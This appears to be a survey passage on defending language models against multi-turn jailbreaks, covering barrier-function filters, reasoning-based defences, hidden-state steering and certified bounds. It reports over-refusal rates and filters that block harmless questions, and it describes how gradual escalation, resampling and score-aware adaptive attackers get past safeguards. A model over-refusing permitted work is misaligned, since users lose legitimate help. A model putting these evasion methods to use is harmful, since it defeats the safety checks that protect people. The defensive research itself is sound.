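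*SafeMT* (2025) tested models that take both images and text and found that harmful replies generally became more common as dialogues got longer. For Gemma-3, the rise from a single prompt to two turns was especially large. A moderator program that reminded the models of their safety policy during the dialogue helped. *SaFeR-Steer* describes a request that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also an image-and-text model, handled safely in one message but not when it was spread over four. A version of the model trained on whole dialogues handled it safely both ways, so a single-message test would have shown no difference between the two versions.

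### Slowing down before the limit

A running total triggers action only when a request would cross the limit. Control engineers often want a system to slow down earlier, and a barrier function is a standard way to do this. It is a function b of the state x that is zero or positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. In the shop, b is the discount still available, 50 minus the total so far. The safeguard then requires at every step that

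b(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) b(xₜ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. One step may therefore use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. Repeating the argument over t steps gives b(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ b(x₀), which is never negative if the conversation starts in a safe state.

With α = 0.5, the same three requests go as follows:

1. The margin is £50 and has to stay at or above £25. A discount of £20 leaves £30, so the safeguard allows it.
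2. The margin now has to stay at or above £15. A discount of £10 leaves £20, so the safeguard allows that too.
3. The margin has to stay at or above £10, but a discount of £25 would take it to −£5. The safeguard intervenes and offers at most £10.

The method needs a prediction of the next state, which in the shop is a subtraction. It also needs an action that always satisfies the condition, such as offering no discount. For a language model, that action can be a refusal, but the state, the prediction and the boundary all have to be learned from data.

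### A learned barrier for dialogue

Hu and colleagues trained their filter on 5,327 conversations in which four automated methods tried to get unwanted replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They succeeded in 2,254 of them. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as unsafe. The filter works like this:

1. An existing language model turns the user's message into a list of numbers, uₜ, that represents its meaning.
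2. A small neural network updates the state of the dialogue, xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ). During training, a second network has to predict the meaning of the reply from this state and the message, so the state has to retain whatever affects the replies.
3. A third network takes the previous state and the new message and estimates the probability of each score. The filter computes r = P(5) − max(P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4)). If r is negative, some safe score is more likely than the unsafe one, so −r serves as the barrier function.
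4. Training pushes r below zero on safe turns. It also pushes r below zero one turn ahead, except near the end of a conversation, and this takes the place of the rule that b may not fall too fast.
5. In use, the filter blocks a message before the target model receives it if r + η is zero or more. The threshold η sets how strict the filter is.

In one sample conversation, r was −0.56 for the first message and about −0.001 for the third. It rose to 0.0002 for the sixth, and the filter blocked that message. Without the filter, the model's reply to it scored 5.

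The one-turn look-ahead seems to help. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and η = 0, adding it to training lowered the success rates of three test methods from 38.5% to 13.5%, 55.5% to 43.0%, and 70.5% to 65.5%.

This filter computes its state from the user's messages but not the model's actual replies, so it is closed-loop with respect to the user and open-loop with respect to the target model. If the same messages lead to a harmless reply in one run and a worrying one in another, the state is the same in both. Hu and colleagues assume that replies to the same messages are consistent enough for this not to matter.

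### Fewer failures and more blocked questions

The main tests used 200 harmful requests and three methods (X, Y and Z) of the four that had supplied training conversations. Method Y escalates gradually. Each cell gives the percentage first without the filter, then with it. The last column shows how often the system refused harmless questions that only sound sensitive.

| Target model | Success of X | Success of Y | Success of Z | Needless refusals |
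|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 78.5 → 37.5 | 7.8 → 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 53.0 → 21.0 | 3.9 → 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 7.4 |

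A filter trained only on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced failures in much stronger models. The smallest relative reduction was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under gradual escalation, where the attack's success rate fell by about a fifth, from 37% to 30%. With 200 requests in each arm, a simple 95% confidence interval for that 7-point difference runs from an increase of about 2 points to a decrease of about 16. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the measured improvement may reflect how that model classifies unsafe replies.

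How much the filter lowers performance depends heavily on the test. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation from 1 to 10, GPT-4o dropped only from 9.35 to 8.77. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. Blocked questions counted as wrong answers, so the filter must have blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would otherwise have got right. Hu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar questions that arrive with no prior conversation.

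Those GPT-4o figures are for η = 0.001. At η = 0, MMLU accuracy was 85.1%, but the three test methods succeeded 21.0%, 48.5% and 64.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.0005 as a compromise. Near that value, the filter still noticeably lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3 8B, from 66.0% without the filter to 60.0% at 0.0004 and 55.8% at 0.0006. A developer who uses the recommended setting should therefore expect more failures than in the best results.

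### Reasoning about the conversation so far

*TRACE* tested the same filter on Llama 3.1 8B with seven multi-turn methods. The average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but results varied widely by method. Two methods dropped to 7.5%, from 45.0% and 86.7%, while three others still succeeded between 74% and 88% of the time. These rates depend on the threshold, and a stricter one might have reduced them, with the drawback already described.

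The paper's own defence trains the target model to reason about the conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. It then answers normally, answers cautiously or declines. Unlike the filter, the model has access to its own earlier replies.

This brought the average success rate down to 14.5%. The model fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, about the same as the 93.0% without the defence. Five of the seven test methods had supplied training conversations. On the other two, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%, so the defence carried over to some extent to methods it was not trained on. The same training on Qwen3-8B lowered the average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

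The trained model also adjusted sensibly to the length of the conversation. In the adversarial tests, it answered normally at 97% of first turns, when there was usually little to object to, and declined at 76% of seventh turns. It almost never noted signs of manipulation in ordinary conversations. Even there, though, its reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn, which makes every reply slower and more expensive.

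More tries still bring more successes. In a separate test with single prompts, the defended Llama model failed on 11.7% of requests within three tries and on 38.3% within ten. The resampling formula gives about 34% for ten tries, based on the rate for three. The defence therefore made each try less likely to succeed, but a controller allowed many tries could make up part of the difference.

### Steering while the model writes

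Soatto and colleagues argued that a user could steer a well-trained model to any meaning. As a remedy, they proposed that a designer shape the sampling process so that it turns away from undesirable states before reaching their boundary, as a robot plans a path around an obstacle, but they did not build such a system. The dialogue filter follows this idea only loosely, because it can block a message but can't influence how the model continues.

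Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, come closer to the original proposal. They apply a barrier function to the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. Let v be the change in the hidden state from one token to the next, and let ∇b be the direction in which b rises fastest. When the new hidden state would lie outside the learned safe region, the method replaces v with the closest change u that satisfies

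∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

This condition is the continuous form of the rule in the shop. Outside the safe region, b is negative, so the condition forces the state back towards safety. A formula gives u directly for up to two constraints, and further constraints can be merged into one, so the method needs no slow search at each token. The model can then continue with safer text instead of refusing. Tran and colleagues report substantially lower success rates for ten attack methods across four model families.

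An engineer can measure the position of a wall that a robot must avoid, but the boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states has to be inferred from examples. Tran and colleagues label each training response as a whole, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even a polite opening phrase. They state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. If the classifier labels the hidden states of a harmful reply as safe, the method will enforce limits that allow that reply.

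### Controllers outside the training data

The theorem behind the dialogue filter has a similar condition. It guarantees that a conversation stays safe if r remains below the threshold for every plausible next message, both now and one turn later. Nobody can list every plausible message, so during training Hu and colleagues assume that the recorded adversarial messages are the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only the message that actually arrives. The theorem therefore applies to the learned networks under that assumption, and experiments are needed to find out what happens with other users.

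One such experiment left methods X and Z out of the filter's training data. On Llama 3 8B, the filter still reduced the success rate of X from 42.5% to 17.5% and that of Z from 40.5% to 15.0%. Fine-tuning the model on safe replies did almost as well against X, at 18.0%, and somewhat worse against Z, at 21.0%. The filter worked against methods it had not been trained on, but X and Z were still automated and broadly similar to the methods in its training data.

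Hu and colleagues also tried a controller with access to the filter's scores. At each turn it drew three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest r. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo with η = 0, its success rate was 43.5%, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary version of method Y. This is weak evidence that the filter withstands adaptation, because the messages with the highest r are the ones the filter is most likely to block. Hu and colleagues expect that stronger adaptive methods could do better. *TRACE* lists controllers with information about the format of its reasoning as an open problem.

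A guarantee against adaptive controllers is possible if one limits the messages they can send. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, give such a bound. If the model stays safe for one turn with probability at least p from every safe state, whatever permitted message arrives, then it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. The bound holds even when the controller adapts to the model's replies, because p already assumes the worst message for each state. But with p = 95%, the bound falls to 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty, and a developer who wants at least 90% can allow only two turns.

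They obtain better bounds by grouping similar states and assuming that a conversation usually keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. For GPT-4o, this raises the lower bound on safety from the simple formula's 44% to 55% for five turns, and from 20% to 32% for ten. They also prove that some systems lose safety at exactly the rate pᵏ, so any improvement depends on structure of this kind. Their method estimates that structure from samples and finds the groups in safe conversations, which may not include the states that a hostile user would cause.

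The guarantee's tightest restriction is on which messages a user may send. In the main experiments, messages could differ from a reference message by at most five characters. That covers typing errors and small attempts to disguise wording, but a user who rephrases a question normally changes far more. The guarantee does not cover gradual escalation. In 100 trials of it, GPT-4o stayed safe for five turns 78% of the time and for ten turns 62%. Both rates are above the certified bounds, but a different method of escalation could produce lower rates without contradicting the theorem.
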